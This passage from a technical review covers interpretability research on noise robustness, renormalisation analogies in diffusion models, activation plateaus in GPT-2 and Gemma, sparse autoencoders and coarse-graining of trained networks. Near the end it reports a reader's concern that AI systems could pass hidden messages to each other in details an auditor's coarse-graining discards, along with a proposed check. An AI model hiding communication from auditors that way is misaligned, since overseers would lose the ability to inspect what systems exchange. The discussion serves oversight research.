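Which features survive also depends on which variables receive the noise. Pan and colleagues compared three features of ImageNet photographs: the class, a mask that marks which pixels belong to each object, and a drawing of the edges. When the noise acted on pixels, the mask became recoverable at heavier noise than the class and contributed more information. An observer can evidently locate an object at noise levels that still hide what it is.

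Many current generators add noise to a compressed representation of the picture instead of to its pixels. Pan and colleagues repeated the measurement with three encoders that produce such representations, and the order of the features depended on the encoder. Only RAE gave the class first, then the mask, then the edges. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because each representation had its own generator. The measured contributions also depend on the order in which the features are counted, since the mask's contribution is what it adds once the class is known. Still, the photographs and features were the same throughout, so a feature's robustness to noise depends on more than the feature itself.

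### How close diffusion is to renormalisation

Part of the connection with renormalisation is exact. In 1984, Joseph Polchinski wrote the renormalisation group as an equation for how a field's interactions change as one gradually removes its short waves. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that the solution is an average over Gaussian noise added to the field. Adding noise to images averages their probability distribution in the same way. A diffusion model learns the *score*, the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy data, which corresponds to the force that the coarse-grained interactions exert on the field.

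The difference lies in how the two processes treat waves of different lengths. Cotler and Rezchikov (2023), in *Renormalizing Diffusion Models*, illustrate this with a renormalisation scheme in which a field φ changes according to

dφ = Δφ dt + dB.

The term Δφ pulls each point towards the average of its neighbours, and dB is random noise. The strength of a wave with wavenumber k is multiplied by exp(−k²t), so at t = 0.1 a wave with k = 1 keeps 90% of its strength and one with k = 4 keeps 20%. A standard diffusion model treats each pixel separately and shrinks all waves by the same factor. Cotler and Rezchikov therefore conclude that standard models do not carry out renormalisation in their sense, although some multiscale models do something very similar.

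*A Renormalization-Group Hierarchy of Stochastic Effective Dynamics Learned through Path Integrals* (2026) points out that in a standard diffusion model, the spectrum of the data determines the order in which waves disappear. A half-noised image therefore has no definite length scale. Smoothing without noise is not renormalisation either. *Predictor-Driven Diffusion for Spatiotemporal Generation* (2026) notes that smoothing deletes the fine detail, whereas adding noise averages over it and so preserves its statistical effect on the larger scales.

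Cotler and Rezchikov also show that the process can have fixed points far from Gaussian, like that of the critical Ising magnet, when it includes renormalisation's rescaling step. Ordinary noising has no rescaling step and turns every distribution into the same Gaussian noise.

Several papers from 2026 build the missing length scale into the model. *Renormalization Group Flow Matching for Scalable Local Generative Modeling* turns waves into noise in order from shortest to longest, so the remaining long waves keep the correlations they had in the data. A soft cutoff separates them from the noise only approximately. *Learning cosmic web environments with diffusion models* applies a similar method to maps of cosmic density and reproduces the average strength of the waves to within about 2% at all scales. *Everything at Every Scale* tests a scale-ordered model on the critical Ising magnet but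 treats renormalisation only as an analogy.

The analogy with renormalisation is looser for photographs. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) calls it "metaphorical but useful". Greenspan and colleagues consider diffusion one of the clearest examples of renormalisation-like behaviour in AI, but not a complete or exact parallel. In physics, the renormalisation flow describes how the interactions of an equilibrium system change with scale, whereas a diffusion model is a trained, approximately reversible process that acts on samples.

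A model that followed renormalisation exactly would still order features by length scale, and the class of a photograph is not a long-wavelength feature. The step from one level of the Random Hierarchy Model to the next is a closer counterpart to the renormalisation flow in a magnet. Its threshold at 29% acts like the critical temperature, with certainty on one side and chance on the other, and each level multiplies a small departure from the threshold by about 1.44. These steps follow the rules that generated the data, which are known for the Random Hierarchy Model but not for photographs.

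## Language-model activations: flat regions and sensitive directions

Text can't become slightly noisier the way pixels can, because the smallest possible change replaces a whole token. But the activations inside a language model are continuous, so researchers can move them by any amount in any direction and see how the output changes.

Most language models are *transformers*, which keep a vector of activations for each token, called the *residual stream*. Each layer in turn adds something to this vector. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. In the basic experiment, researchers replace one token's residual stream x at an early layer with x + αd, where d is a direction of length 1 and α is a distance, and run the remaining layers as usual.

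The usual measure of the effect is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original next-token probabilities P and the new ones Q,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(token) ln[P(token)/Q(token)],

summed over all possible tokens. It is zero if nothing has changed. If the model first gave two tokens 50% each, and the perturbation shifts this to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51.

### Plateaus and stable regions

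Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, ran the experiment on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream. They rotated the activations of real text towards random directions while keeping their length constant. The KL divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40°, which moves an activation by 68% of its length, and then rose. When they started instead from artificial activations, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, the divergence rose immediately. They named the flat region around real activations an *activation plateau*.

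In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved a model's activation in a straight line from its value on one prompt to its value on another. For two prompts that differed only in their last word, "very" or "in", the output stayed close to that of the first prompt, jumped, and then stayed close to that of the second. When the last words were "mist" and "dust", which fit the sentence equally well, the output changed at an even rate. They infer that the first two prompts lie in separate *stable regions* and the second two share one. But their curves show each change as a fraction of the total change, so an even rate does not show that the total was small. The two kinds of pair also looked more alike in larger models.

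They repeated the test with 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages on five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was steeper in larger models and grew steeper during training, while models with random weights showed almost no jump. Moving between two dissimilar prompts usually crossed only one boundary, yet hundreds or thousands of the model's internal gates changed sign. A stable region therefore behaves much like a value of a macro-variable: many micro-variables can change within it without much effect on the output. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma, although experiments in 2026 did find plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

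### Error correction or a by-product?

Heimersheim and Mendel designed their experiment to test a theory about *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by 1/√768, or about 0.036. If 100 features are active with strength 1, their overlaps partly cancel, typically leaving a false signal of about 0.36 along the direction of an absent feature. Such errors would build up from layer to layer unless the network suppressed them. A random perturbation would resemble this interference, spread thinly over thousands of features, so a network that suppresses the interference would suppress the perturbation too.

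The plateaus might instead be a by-product of *LayerNorm*, which rescales each vector to a standard size, or of the final conversion to probabilities, which can flatten small differences. A commenter on the report objected more generally that plateaus should appear with or without superposition, because any accurate model must give similar outputs for similar inputs, and a random direction barely overlaps with the few directions that matter to the output. Heimersheim conceded that the results do not test superposition, but replied that the need for stability does not explain how the layers achieve it.

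Normalisation is easier to test, because researchers can remove it. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, compared GPT-2 Large with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, and found almost identical plateaus. They then froze parts of the ordinary model at their average outputs. Freezing the attention blocks, which move information between tokens, had little effect, but freezing the MLP blocks, which apply nonlinear functions to each token separately, eliminated the plateaus.

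LayerNorm therefore isn't necessary, at least in a model that began with it and may have learned a substitute. It isn't sufficient either, since Janiak and colleagues' untrained models also had normalisation.

Shinkle and Heimersheim also found that plateaus become flatter and more sharply separated with each layer. A simple rule shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation lies a fraction p of the way from prompt A to prompt B, and each layer changes p to 3p² − 2p³, which moves it towards whichever prompt is nearer. Over five layers, a starting value of 40% falls to 35%, 28%, 20%, 10% and then 3%, while a starting value of 60% rises to 97%. Each layer changes p smoothly, but together the layers nearly produce an abrupt threshold. Real layers need not follow this rule, and the experiment does not show that the states the activations move towards are discrete features.

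### Choosing the noise to compare with

The theory of error correction also predicts that a perturbation along a feature's direction will leave the plateau sooner than one along an arbitrary direction. Testing this requires candidate features and a fair way to choose the arbitrary directions.

The usual candidates come from a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), an autoencoder that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a small number of active parts. It approximates each activation as

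x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a learned direction, and most of the strengths fᵢ(x) are zero. The average number of strengths that are not zero is called L0. Researchers hope that each direction dᵢ is a feature the model uses, but training rewards only accurate and sparse reconstruction.

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions and measured how much the model's predictions changed. For comparison, he moved each activation the same distance in a random direction. The SAE reconstructions changed the predictions roughly two to four and a half times as much, measured by KL divergence, so he called their errors pathological.

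His comparison used *isotropic* noise, which is equally likely to point in any direction, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose ten of the 768 directions account for half of the variation. Isotropic noise puts 1.3% of its squared length in those ten, while noise with the same covariance as real activations puts half of it there. If the later layers depend mostly on directions that vary a lot, isotropic noise will look harmless for reasons unrelated to features.

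Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated Gurnee's experiment with better-matched noise on about two million tokens. They also found a flaw in Heimersheim and Mendel's comparison, which had moved an activation x towards another activation t. The direction t − x contains −x, so moving along it also removes part of x. Halfway to t, for example, the activation is (x + t)/2, and every feature of x has half its original strength. Lee and Heimersheim replaced this direction with the difference between two activations unrelated to x.

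Directions that included −x changed the output more than directions without it. When Lee and Heimersheim left out −x, differences between real activations had almost the same effect as differences between random vectors with matching covariance. Heimersheim and Mendel had earlier taken the stronger effect of real activations as a sign that feature directions are special, but Heimersheim later added a note saying he was less confident in that result.

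The SAE results also changed with covariance-matched noise as the baseline. Reconstruction errors no longer stood out at layer 6, although the comparison varied between layers. SAE feature directions always affected the output more than isotropic noise did, but whether they affected it more than the matched noise depended on the type of SAE and its L0. Directions from SAEs with a lower L0 had larger effects.

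Isotropic noise is the right comparison for testing whether an SAE's error is worse than an arbitrary displacement of the same length, while matched noise is better for testing whether the error does more damage than ordinary variation between activations. An SAE whose error does no more damage than matched noise can still distort the model's predictions badly, because the matched noise does too.

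SAE errors have a structure that random noise does not reproduce. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector and over 90% of its length. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tried to build realistic activations from SAE features. Matching the statistics and geometry of real feature combinations helped, but the artificial activations still lacked the plateaus that surround real ones.

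The usual quality scores for SAEs also do not replace a perturbation test. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) reports that in many settings, SAEs fitted to transformers with random weights score about as well as SAEs fitted to trained transformers, both on reconstruction and on how easily an automatic system can describe their features. Plateaus distinguish trained models from random ones, so they are better evidence of something the model has learned.

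Which ability appears fragile can depend on whether a perturbation changes an activation's direction or its length. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) tested Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Changing the direction increased prediction error up to 43 times as much as changing the length did, but changing the length did more harm to subject–verb agreement. The pattern was different in other model families. Experiments that keep the length constant, as most plateau experiments do, cannot detect damage caused by changes in length.

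### Candidate features in larger models

Recent experiments construct feature directions more directly, by averaging the difference in activations between pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". *Finding features in transformers* (2026) constructed these *contrastive directions* for gender, for English versus Mandarin and for Python versus Haskell in three models with up to 9 billion parameters. Activations left the plateau at much smaller angles when moved along these directions than when moved along random differences between activations. SAE directions mostly behaved like the random ones.

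However, the experiment moved English prompts away from English and towards Mandarin. Part of the strong response may therefore come from removing what the prompt already contained, as in the comparison Lee and Heimersheim criticised.

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) uses a test that does not depend on how sensitive each direction is. It compares two candidate directions with mixtures of the two. If a network responds to features individually, a perturbation split between two features should need to be larger to leave the plateau than one along either feature alone.

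They perturbed activations at an early layer and measured how far the activations near the end of the model moved. Let s₁ and s₂ be the sizes of perturbation needed to leave the plateau along each direction alone, measured as the sine of the rotation angle. Let s be the size needed along a mixture at an angle φ between them. They fitted the exponent p in

(s cos φ / s₁)ᵖ + (s sin φ / s₂)ᵖ = 1.

With p = 2 and s₁ = s₂, this equation describes a circle, so every mixture leaves the plateau at the same distance as the pure directions. With larger p, the boundary bulges outwards between the pure directions, and an even mixture has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as either pure perturbation to leave the plateau. This factor approaches √2 (about 1.41) as p grows.

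The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B. The last column follows from the median.

| Type of direction | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra size needed for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| SAE features, most active | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| Found by searching for large effects (MELBO) | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |
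| Random differences between activations | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |

The random differences are the strictest control because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim constructed them like the contrastive directions, but from randomly paired prompts. These differences inherit the covariance of real activations and still give an exponent of about 2. The exponent for contrastive directions stayed above 2 in five other models, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, and when the researchers changed the layers, text source, threshold or response measure.

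The effect is consistent but small, perhaps partly because the candidate directions are imperfect. In a toy network with 1,024 neurons and at least four times as many known features, the true feature directions gave exponents between 3 and 3.4. Rotating them until their cosine similarity with the true directions was about 0.8 reduced the exponents to between 2.3 and 2.6, close to the values for the language models. The toy network differs too much from a transformer for this match to measure how far the contrastive directions are from the true ones.

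SAE features do better here than in *Finding features in transformers*, but the two results are compatible because a direction can be more sensitive than its mixtures with other features without being more sensitive than a random direction. The later experiment also used only the most active SAE features of one model.

These exponents favour error correction that treats features individually. A response with p = 2 cannot do this under superposition, because it has at most as many independent sensitivities as the residual stream has dimensions, and there are more features than dimensions. But Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge other explanations. For instance, real activations may lie on a curved surface of lower dimension, with the layers moving stray activations back onto it. They also searched for the directions with the largest p and found, in preliminary work, that many of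 these did not otherwise behave like features. They therefore regard an exponent above 2 as necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

In these experiments, the model's state hardly responds to generic noise, which makes it a plausible macro-variable. The candidate features, however, are directions along which the model is unusually easy to disturb. Ranking directions by how little the output changes along them would therefore put the features near the bottom, much as ranking image classifiers by their robustness to noise put many of the worst ones near the top.

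### Removing parts of the network at random

In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) added noise to the weights of small image classifiers instead of their activations. A network that distinguished two very different digits tolerated more noise than one that separated 7s from 9s. The robustness of a whole network therefore depends partly on how fine its distinctions are.

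*Parameter decomposition* perturbs a network's weights to find meaningful parts. It splits the weights into *components* that sum to the original network and looks for the few that matter for each input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposed that if the other components play no part, removing them wholly or partly, in any combination, should not change the output.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) turns this into a training procedure. For each input, a learned function gives every component i an importance gᵢ between 0 and 1. The procedure multiplies each component by a random number between gᵢ and 1, adds the components together, and trains the result to match the original network's output. A component with gᵢ = 1 stays intact, while one with gᵢ = 0 can shrink to any fraction of its size. A component is therefore important to the extent that randomly shrinking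 it would change the output. A useful decomposition must also keep the number of important components small, because the output would match trivially if every component had an importance of 1.

A made-up example shows why the combinations matter. Suppose 50 components each raise an output by 0.1 and another 50 each lower it by 0.1. Removing all 100 changes nothing, so they would seem unimportant in a test that removes them all together. Multiplying each by an independent random number between 0 and 1 gives a typical error of 0.29. Removing only the 50 that raise the output changes it by 5. Random scaling therefore reveals a problem that removing all 100 misses, but it greatly understates the worst case because independent changes mostly cancel.

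*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* tested its method on toy models. Each component it finds lies within one layer and is a rank-one matrix, the simplest possible form, so a further step must group the components of any larger mechanism. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (October 2026) extends the approach to a language model with a method called adversarial parameter decomposition. This method requires every subset that contains the important components to reproduce the output, which would rule out the 100 cancelling components even if random removal missed them. A meaningful part must therefore survive the worst available removal instead of just typical noise, though only among the components that the decomposition treats as unimportant.

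## Coarse-graining a trained network: proposals and first tests

The experiments on language models tested one direction or component at a time. Renormalising a magnet goes further and shows which details each coarser description can leave out. Greenspan and colleagues, many of them physicists, want to do the same for trained networks, an agenda they call *scale-aware interpretability*. Some parts of the agenda have early results, and other groups have begun to test related ideas.

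### The network's coarse-graining and the analyst's

The agenda distinguishes *implicit* renormalisation, in which the network itself discards detail during training or as it processes an input, from *explicit* renormalisation, in which an analyst uses a tool to produce a coarser description of the trained network.

A sparse autoencoder is an example of an explicit tool. With few features available, it may find a single feature for "scientist", and with more it may find separate ones for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. The number of features acts as a scale, but the analyst sets it and can always increase it. Greenspan and colleagues argue that the tool's finest resolution should match the finest distinctions the network has learned. How to check this is one of the problems they hope to solve.

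A coarse-graining scheme needs a *scale*, which orders details from fine to coarse, and a *cutoff*, below which it drops them. It also needs a notion of *locality* to determine which parts count as neighbours. The grid of an Ising magnet supplies all three. For a network, the agenda lists several candidate scales, including noise level, length of text and the eigenvalues of a kernel (a measure of how similarly the network treats two inputs). It conjectures that training gives each network its own cutoff. The evidence is indirect. Kernel eigenvalues sometimes drop sharply, and activations hardly vary in some directions.

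The analyst must also choose an observable, such as accuracy on a task, and say how much error in it is acceptable. A feature can be relevant to one observable and irrelevant to another. The hope is to guarantee that changing only the discarded details will never alter the observable by more than a stated amount ε.

Such a guarantee requires more than a test with random noise. Suppose an observable is a weighted sum of activations, and the analyst discards 1,000 directions that each have a weight of 0.01. A random perturbation of length 1 within those directions typically changes the observable by 0.01, but the worst one changes it by 0.01 × √1000 ≈ 0.32. In a real network, the bound would also have to account for every nonlinear layer between the perturbed activations and the observable.

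Greenspan and colleagues expect to prove such bounds first for toy models under restricted conditions. They think probabilistic bounds are a more reasonable target than strict ones, and they warn that either kind might weaken in realistic networks. They also warn about what physicists call *dangerously irrelevant* variables, which shrink under coarse-graining but still affect large-scale behaviour, so deleting them because they look small would give the wrong answer.

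### What the cited evidence supports

The firmest result in the agenda's appendices concerns networks so wide that their predictions follow from a fixed kernel. The kernel has modes, which are patterns across the inputs, and each mode has an eigenvalue λ. In a standard approximation, training on n examples with noise variance σ² recovers a fraction

λ / (λ + σ²/n)

of each mode. With σ² = 0.1 and 1,000 examples, the network learns 99% of a mode with λ = 0.01 but only 1% of a mode with λ = 0.000001.

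In a 2025 paper, Howard, Jefferson, Maiti and Ringel, two of whom also worked on the agenda, removed the unlearnable modes step by step. Each step slightly changes the noise variance, so the remaining modes behave as if the data were noisier. The procedure stops at the first mode that can be learned from the data, so the amount of data sets the cutoff. Greenspan and colleagues report that the calculation predicts how error falls with more data on many real data sets. This is renormalisation in a fairly full sense, but a fixed kernel cannot acquire new features during training, which are what interpretability researchers most want to explain.

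The evidence about learned features is weaker. In 2014, Mehta and Schwab argued that restricted Boltzmann machines carry out a form of Kadanoff's coarse-graining. Later work found that these machines often miss the large-scale variables, as in the dimer experiment, where a standard machine picked out the distracting spin pairs. Another method describes images of handwritten digits by the correlations between their parts. Correlations among up to three parts were enough to generate digits that a classifier could recognise, but handwritten digits are an easy case.

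The appendices also cite two newer kinds of sparse autoencoder. One trains small dictionaries of features nested inside larger ones, and the small dictionaries learn mainly coarse features. The other picks the feature that best explains an activation, subtracts it and repeats, and its early picks tend to be coarse. Greenspan and colleagues take the agreement as a sign that the coarse-to-fine order belongs to the network's representations. But both methods favour features that remove a lot of reconstruction error early on, as features that apply to many inputs often do. The agreement may therefore come partly from this shared preference.

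### Choosing neurons by mapping entropy

A simple form of explicit coarse-graining is to keep some of a layer's neurons and ignore the rest. In *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026) choose which neurons to keep without using labels. They record only the sign of each activation, so every input produces a pattern of signs, φ. The share of inputs that produce φ is p(φ).

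Patterns that differ only in the discarded neurons become indistinguishable. To measure the loss, the method adds up the probability of each such group and divides it equally among the patterns in the group, which gives a reconstructed distribution p̄. The *mapping entropy* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

S = Σ p(φ) log[p(φ)/p̄(φ)].

The best selection of a given size is the one with the lowest S.

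In a made-up layer of four neurons, the first three always have the same sign, which is positive for half the inputs. The fourth is independent of them and positive for 90% of the inputs. The table shows what happens if we keep only one neuron.

| Sign pattern | Actual share | Reconstructed from one of the first three | Reconstructed from the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + + | 45% | 25% | 45% |
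| + + + − | 5% | 25% | 5% |
| − − − + | 45% | 25% | 45% |
| − − − − | 5% | 25% | 5% |
| Mapping entropy | | 0.53 bits | 0 |

Mapping entropy favours the fourth neuron, whereas a noise test would favour the value that the other three share. If noise flips each sign with probability 0.05, a majority vote recovers the shared value 99.3% of the time, while the fourth neuron's sign is correct 95% of the time. Repetition makes a value robust to noise, but mapping entropy involves no perturbation and does not favour repeated values. It favours neurons that explain why some patterns are more common than others, and discarding a value that splits the inputs evenly can leave mapping entropy unchanged.

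Mele and colleagues first tested the method on a case where they knew what it should find. A small "teacher" network generated the correct outputs, and a "student" with five times as many hidden neurons had to match them. In an artificial version, each student neuron was a copy of a teacher neuron with an adjustable mismatch η. When the copies were exact, the method selected one copy of each teacher neuron: two of the ten student neurons in the smaller network and five of the 25 in the larger.

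That success is less impressive than it looks, because the teacher's neurons are independent and each is positive half the time, so all the sign patterns are about equally common. Giving the patterns equal probability is therefore almost correct whichever neurons one keeps, and only chance variation in the sample favours the complete set.

Trained students ended with a mismatch of about 0.04. In the artificial version, two copies with that mismatch differ in sign on only about 2% of inputs. Even so, the smallest selection that represented all the teacher neurons equally grew from 2 to 4 neurons in the smaller network and from 5 to 15 in the larger. Mele and colleagues interpret the increase as a measure of the variability left in the student. It also means that the criterion adds neurons to capture small differences that hardly affect the output.

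The next task was to classify signals of 50 numbers as smooth or rough. The network had 30 hidden neurons, which training divided into two equal groups. The *localised* neurons each responded to a short stretch of the signal, and the *oscillatory* neurons had weights that alternated in sign along the whole signal. Either group alone could separate the two classes.

Of the about 155 million ways to choose 15 of the 30 neurons, those with the lowest mapping entropy came almost entirely from one group. After 100 passes through the training data, the localised group had the lower mapping entropy, 0.26 against 0.31. After 1,000 passes, its value had risen to 0.38, while that of the oscillatory group had stayed between 0.31 and 0.33. The best very small selections were still localised at that point, but the best selections of ten or more were almost entirely oscillatory. Which neurons were "relevant"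 therefore depended on the stage of training and on how many the analyst kept, although both groups could do the task.

The researchers tested whether the selected neurons were useful by removing the others and measuring accuracy. For the signals, they first readjusted the network's output threshold, because accuracy would otherwise have been close to 50% for any selection. Selections of 8 or 12 neurons usually did better than most random selections of the same size, but at 22 neurons there was almost no difference. A network that distinguished randomly shifted 1s from 7s gave a similar result, with the clearest advantage at 3 to 12 neurons out of 30.

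Activation statistics alone therefore give some indication of which neurons matter. Random selection is a weak baseline, though, and Mele and colleagues leave comparisons with weight size or gradients to future work. They also leave open whether the neurons they select are unusually sensitive to perturbation.

### Broader data and the Hierarchical Feature Model

Researchers often compare a network's successive layers to successive steps of renormalisation. In *Absolute abstraction* (2024, revised March 2026), Orientale Caputo, Seiffert and colleagues object that this covers only half of the procedure, because a renormalisation step coarsens the system and then rescales it. They propose that training on a broader range of data corresponds to rescaling. For example, a zoologist who knows the animals of one continent and then discovers another continent needs new broad categories, and with limited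 memory has to give up some fine distinctions to make room for them.

They describe a layer by n yes/no features, ordered from coarse to fine, and the probability of each combination. One step of their transformation works as follows:

1. Add a new coarsest feature, which is on or off with equal probability and independent of the others.
2. With probability α, switch all the features off. The value of α keeps the entropy of the n features the same from one step to the next.
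3. Discard the finest feature.

They prove that repeating this leads to a single distribution for a given entropy, whatever the starting point. With three features and α = 0.2, it is:

| Finest feature that is on | Combinations | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 000 | 0.376 |
| First | 100 | 0.176 |
| Second | 010, 110 | 0.096 |
| Third | 001, 101, 011, 111 | 0.064 |

Another step leaves these numbers unchanged. For example, 100 arises from 000 or 001 when the new feature is on and no reset occurs, which has probability 0.8 × ½ × (0.376 + 0.064) = 0.176.

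The distribution describes the coarsest features of a *Hierarchical Feature Model* with infinitely many features. In that model, the probability of a combination of features depends only on the finest active one. If that is feature number m, the probability is proportional to exp(−gm), where g controls how quickly finer detail becomes rare. The mathematics is sound, but the result depends on the chosen steps, and in particular on the assumption that each new broad feature is unrelated to all the old ones. Experiments are needed to test whether networks learn this way.

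The first experiment used deep belief networks (stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines) with ten hidden layers. Orientale Caputo and colleagues trained them on a growing collection of handwritten digits, letters, pictures of clothing and, in some runs, small photographs. They then measured how far the distribution of states in layers 5 to 9 was from the Hierarchical Feature Model. The distance generally fell when depth and the breadth of the data increased together. At a fixed depth, however, broader data first brought a layer closer to the model and then moved it further away.

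They take this as evidence that breadth has to come with depth. The reversal could also mean that the networks were running out of capacity, and in one run adding the photographs made the representation collapse. The order in which they added the data sets also affected how smoothly the layers approached the model.

The second experiment gave a more consistent result. It used autoencoders with 12 units in their narrowest layer, and data ranging from images of the digit 2 to a collection of digits, letters and clothing. The distance from the predicted distribution fell as the networks got deeper and the data broader. In a network with six hidden layers trained on the broadest data, the ten most common of the layer's 4,096 possible states were also the ten most probable under the theory.

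This fit had a good deal of freedom. The units of a network have no natural order, so the researchers searched for the order, among 479 million, that best matched the model, and they fitted g as well. The fitted g approached the value at which the predicted distribution becomes uniform, so part of the trend may show only that broader data make a network use its states more evenly. The match between the most common states suggests that this is not the whole explanation, but a stronger test would give other simple models the same freedom to reorder the units.

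Even a perfect fit would not identify any meaningful variables. The model is universal because it contains nothing about the data. The weights connecting the layer to the input encode what each feature represents. Orientale Caputo and colleagues therefore propose distance from the model as a measure of how abstract a representation is.

### Finding slow variables from a spectral gap

The blog post *Fruit of Preterition*, marked as written with the AI model Claude, proposes a way to let the network determine the number of macro-variables. It starts from the *tangent kernel*, which measures how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output on another. For a network with one output f, the entry for inputs xᵢ and xⱼ is

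Kᵢⱼ = ∇f(xᵢ) · ∇f(xⱼ),

where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the network's weights. The proposal turns this table into a random walk that moves most often between strongly coupled inputs. Groups of such inputs trap the walker for a long time, and these groups become the macro-variables.

A small Markov chain on four inputs, A, B, C and D, shows how to find the traps. From A, the walker stays put with probability 0.69, moves to B with probability 0.29, and moves to C or D with probability 0.01 each. The same rule applies to the other inputs, with C and D as the second pair. The eigenvalues of this chain are 1, 0.96, 0.4 and 0.4. Each is the factor by which one pattern of probability shrinks per step.

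The eigenvalue 1 corresponds to the long-run distribution, which never changes, 0.96 to the difference between the pairs, and each 0.4 to the difference between the two members of a pair. After ten steps, the correlation with the starting pair is still 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66, while the correlation with the starting position within the pair is 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001. The *spectral gap* between 0.96 and 0.4 separates one slow variable, the pair, from the fast ones. Two eigenvalues, 1 and 0.96, lie above the gap, so the method gives two groups.

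If the walker instead stays put with probability 0.55 and moves to each of the other inputs with probability 0.15, the eigenvalues are 1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. The gap now comes after the first eigenvalue, so the method finds a single group. When it finds several groups, it gives each input a degree of membership in each, so an input can belong partly to two.

A slow variable is robust to noise in that it survives many random steps. The magnetisation survived across the Ising cylinder for much the same reason, but the steps there followed the physical layout of the spins. Here the analyst constructs the walk from a static table, which *Fruit of Preterition* acknowledges is a modelling choice. Different ways of turning the table into probabilities can change the gap, so the gap depends on that choice as well as on the network.

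The post reports no experiments but suggests one. The same kind of kernel can show which weights act together, and the author expects the groups to look hard to tell apart because a weight may play different roles for different inputs. The test would group the inputs first, then recompute the weights' kernel within each group. If the gaps are no clearer than before, the explanation is wrong. Even if they are clearer, someone would still have to disable a group of weights and check that only the expected inputs are affected.

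### Which scale is the right one?

The main objection to all these proposals is that a network has no agreed measure of distance, so different scales can select different features. In a long text, the topic and the speaker stay the same over many sentences, so ordering features by how much text they span would rank these two as coarse and keep them, while a single "not" would rank as fine detail. Ordering features by their effect on the answer could reverse the ranking, because the "not" may decide whether the answer is yes or no.

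Greenspan and colleagues accept that the natural scales of networks have not been discovered yet. They suspect that a single scale, if one exists, will combine those that researchers can measure now. Their main reply is that in physics, many coarse-graining schemes lead to the same large-scale theory. Networks might behave similarly, though Greenspan and colleagues expect different scales usually to produce different flows, only some of which may converge.

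The reply is reasonable for predicting behaviour but weaker for interpretation. According to the agenda, physicists can describe the critical Ising magnet either with spins or with another, mathematically equivalent set of variables. A smoothing step that is local in the second description becomes non-local when they translate it back into spins. Both versions give the same large-scale behaviour, which is usually all a physicist needs. An interpretability researcher also wants to know what the variables mean, and their meaning may differ between the two descriptions.

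One way to obtain a distance is to count connections, as Gökmen and others did in 2024 when they extended the mutual-information method for magnets and dimers to irregular networks. This doesn't carry over easily to a fully connected layer, where every neuron is linked to the same neurons in the previous layer, so every pair is equally far apart. Any useful distance would have to depend on connection strengths or on activations, which again leaves several choices.

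The same difficulty came up in 2025 in online discussion of an early outline of the agenda. One exchange concerned attention, which lets a language model connect distant words directly. A proponent replied that long-range connections change the type of renormalisation without ruling it out. The proponent conceded, however, that networks have no natural measure of locality and that the available measures probably pick up different relationships between features.

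Another reader objected to the outline's description of learning as a flow towards finer structure, because a network generalises by discarding detail. The reply was that both views can be right. Training adds detail to a simple initial picture of the data, while the layers of a trained classifier remove detail that doesn't affect the label. Even the processing of a single input can count as refinement if one chooses a different scale.

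A third reader argued that if a network has, say, six stable coarse-grainings and an auditor checks only one, AI systems could pass hidden messages to each other in the details that this one discards. The reader suggested checking several coarse-grainings and looking for what they have in common. The proponent agreed that this could help but doubted that anyone could list them all.

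## Useful features that small perturbations destroy

A coarse description of a network can mislead if the details it omits affect the output, and image classifiers depend on many such details. In 2013, researchers reported making accurate classifiers mislabel photographs by changing the pixels too slightly for people to notice. An experiment published in 2019 suggested that these changes often alter patterns that really help predict the label. Many had previously thought the errors were accidents, caused by chance patterns in the training data or by the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions.

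### Why random noise rarely finds them

A linear classifier computes s = w·x + b from an image x and chooses between two classes by the sign of s. If the image lies at a distance r from the boundary where s = 0, the shortest way across is a step of length r along w. In d dimensions, the component of a random step along w is typically 1/√d of the step's length, so random noise has to be about √d times as long as the worst-case step to cross the boundary.

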